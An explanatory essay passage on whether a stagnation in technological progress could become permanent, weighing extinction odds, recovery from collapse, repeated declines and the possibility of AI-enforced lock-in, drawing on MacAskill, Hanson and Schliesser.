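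The simplest way for a pause to become permanent is for people to die out before it ends. If both a restart and extinction have a constant chance of happening in each century, the chance that extinction comes first is

extinction risk ÷ (extinction risk + chance of a restart)

The table uses MacAskill's range for the risk.

| Average wait for a restart | Extinction comes first if the risk is 0.1% a century | Extinction comes first if the risk is 1% a century |
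|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1% | 9% |
| 10,000 years | 9% | 50% |
| 100,000 years | 50% | 91% |

A pause of around a thousand years would probably end in a restart. The outcome of a much longer pause depends on the risk of disaster, and nobody knows how stagnation would affect that risk. A poorer world with fewer people might build fewer dangerous weapons, but it would also have fewer people to spare in a disaster. Overcoming Bias suggests that economic decline could sour the public mood and lead to more conflict. MacAskill adds that a pause would increase the total risk, because people would still face the dangers of new technology after the restart.

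People could also survive a disaster without recovering from it. MacAskill estimates about a 1% chance that a catastrophe this century sends the world back to preindustrial technology, and at least a 95% chance that the world would then recover. He would lower the chance of recovery to below 90% if people had already burned the easily accessible fossil fuels, because industrializing again would be harder without them. A long pause would make recovery less likely if people kept burning coal because they hadn't found a better source of energy.

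A restart might not last either. MacAskill gives an example about collapse that also applies to stagnation. Suppose you are 90% confident that civilisation is robust, with a 1% chance of collapsing in the century after it reaches our level of technology, and 10% confident that it is fragile, with a 40% chance. If it collapses, you should become 82% confident that it is fragile, and the chance of a second collapse after a recovery is about 33%. Similarly, one long pause would be evidence that rich societies tend to stop having children, and the next rich society might do the same. Hanson has written that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find better ways of adapting their cultures.

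Repeated declines wouldn't necessarily stop technology from advancing. If λ is 1, only the total amount of research matters. If β is also 3, a world whose population rose and fell around an average of two billion would therefore reach ten times today's technology in about 130,000 years. But this works only if each civilisation inherits what the last one knew. If every decline wiped out most of the gains made since the previous one, the cycle could go on until the species died out.

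A culture that rejected research would have to be worldwide and extremely stable to make a pause permanent. A group that broke away and did research would eventually gain an advantage, so someone would have to stop groups from breaking away. Without advanced AI, no government has a good way of doing that for ten thousand years, because rulers die and their successors want different things.

Advanced AI might make a permanent slowdown possible. Schliesser quotes an argument cited by MacAskill that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution based on such AI and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years. Schliesser objects that this requires the great powers to agree to something close to world peace. Such an agreement is unlikely, although they would need to reach it only once.

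When MacAskill offers the reassurance that cultures keep changing, he assumes that nobody has human-level AI, because he thinks a world that had it wouldn't be stagnating. But science could also stay human-only in a world that had built such AI and decided to keep it out of research. If that world used AI to enforce the decision, later generations might be unable to reverse it, even if nearly everyone wanted to.
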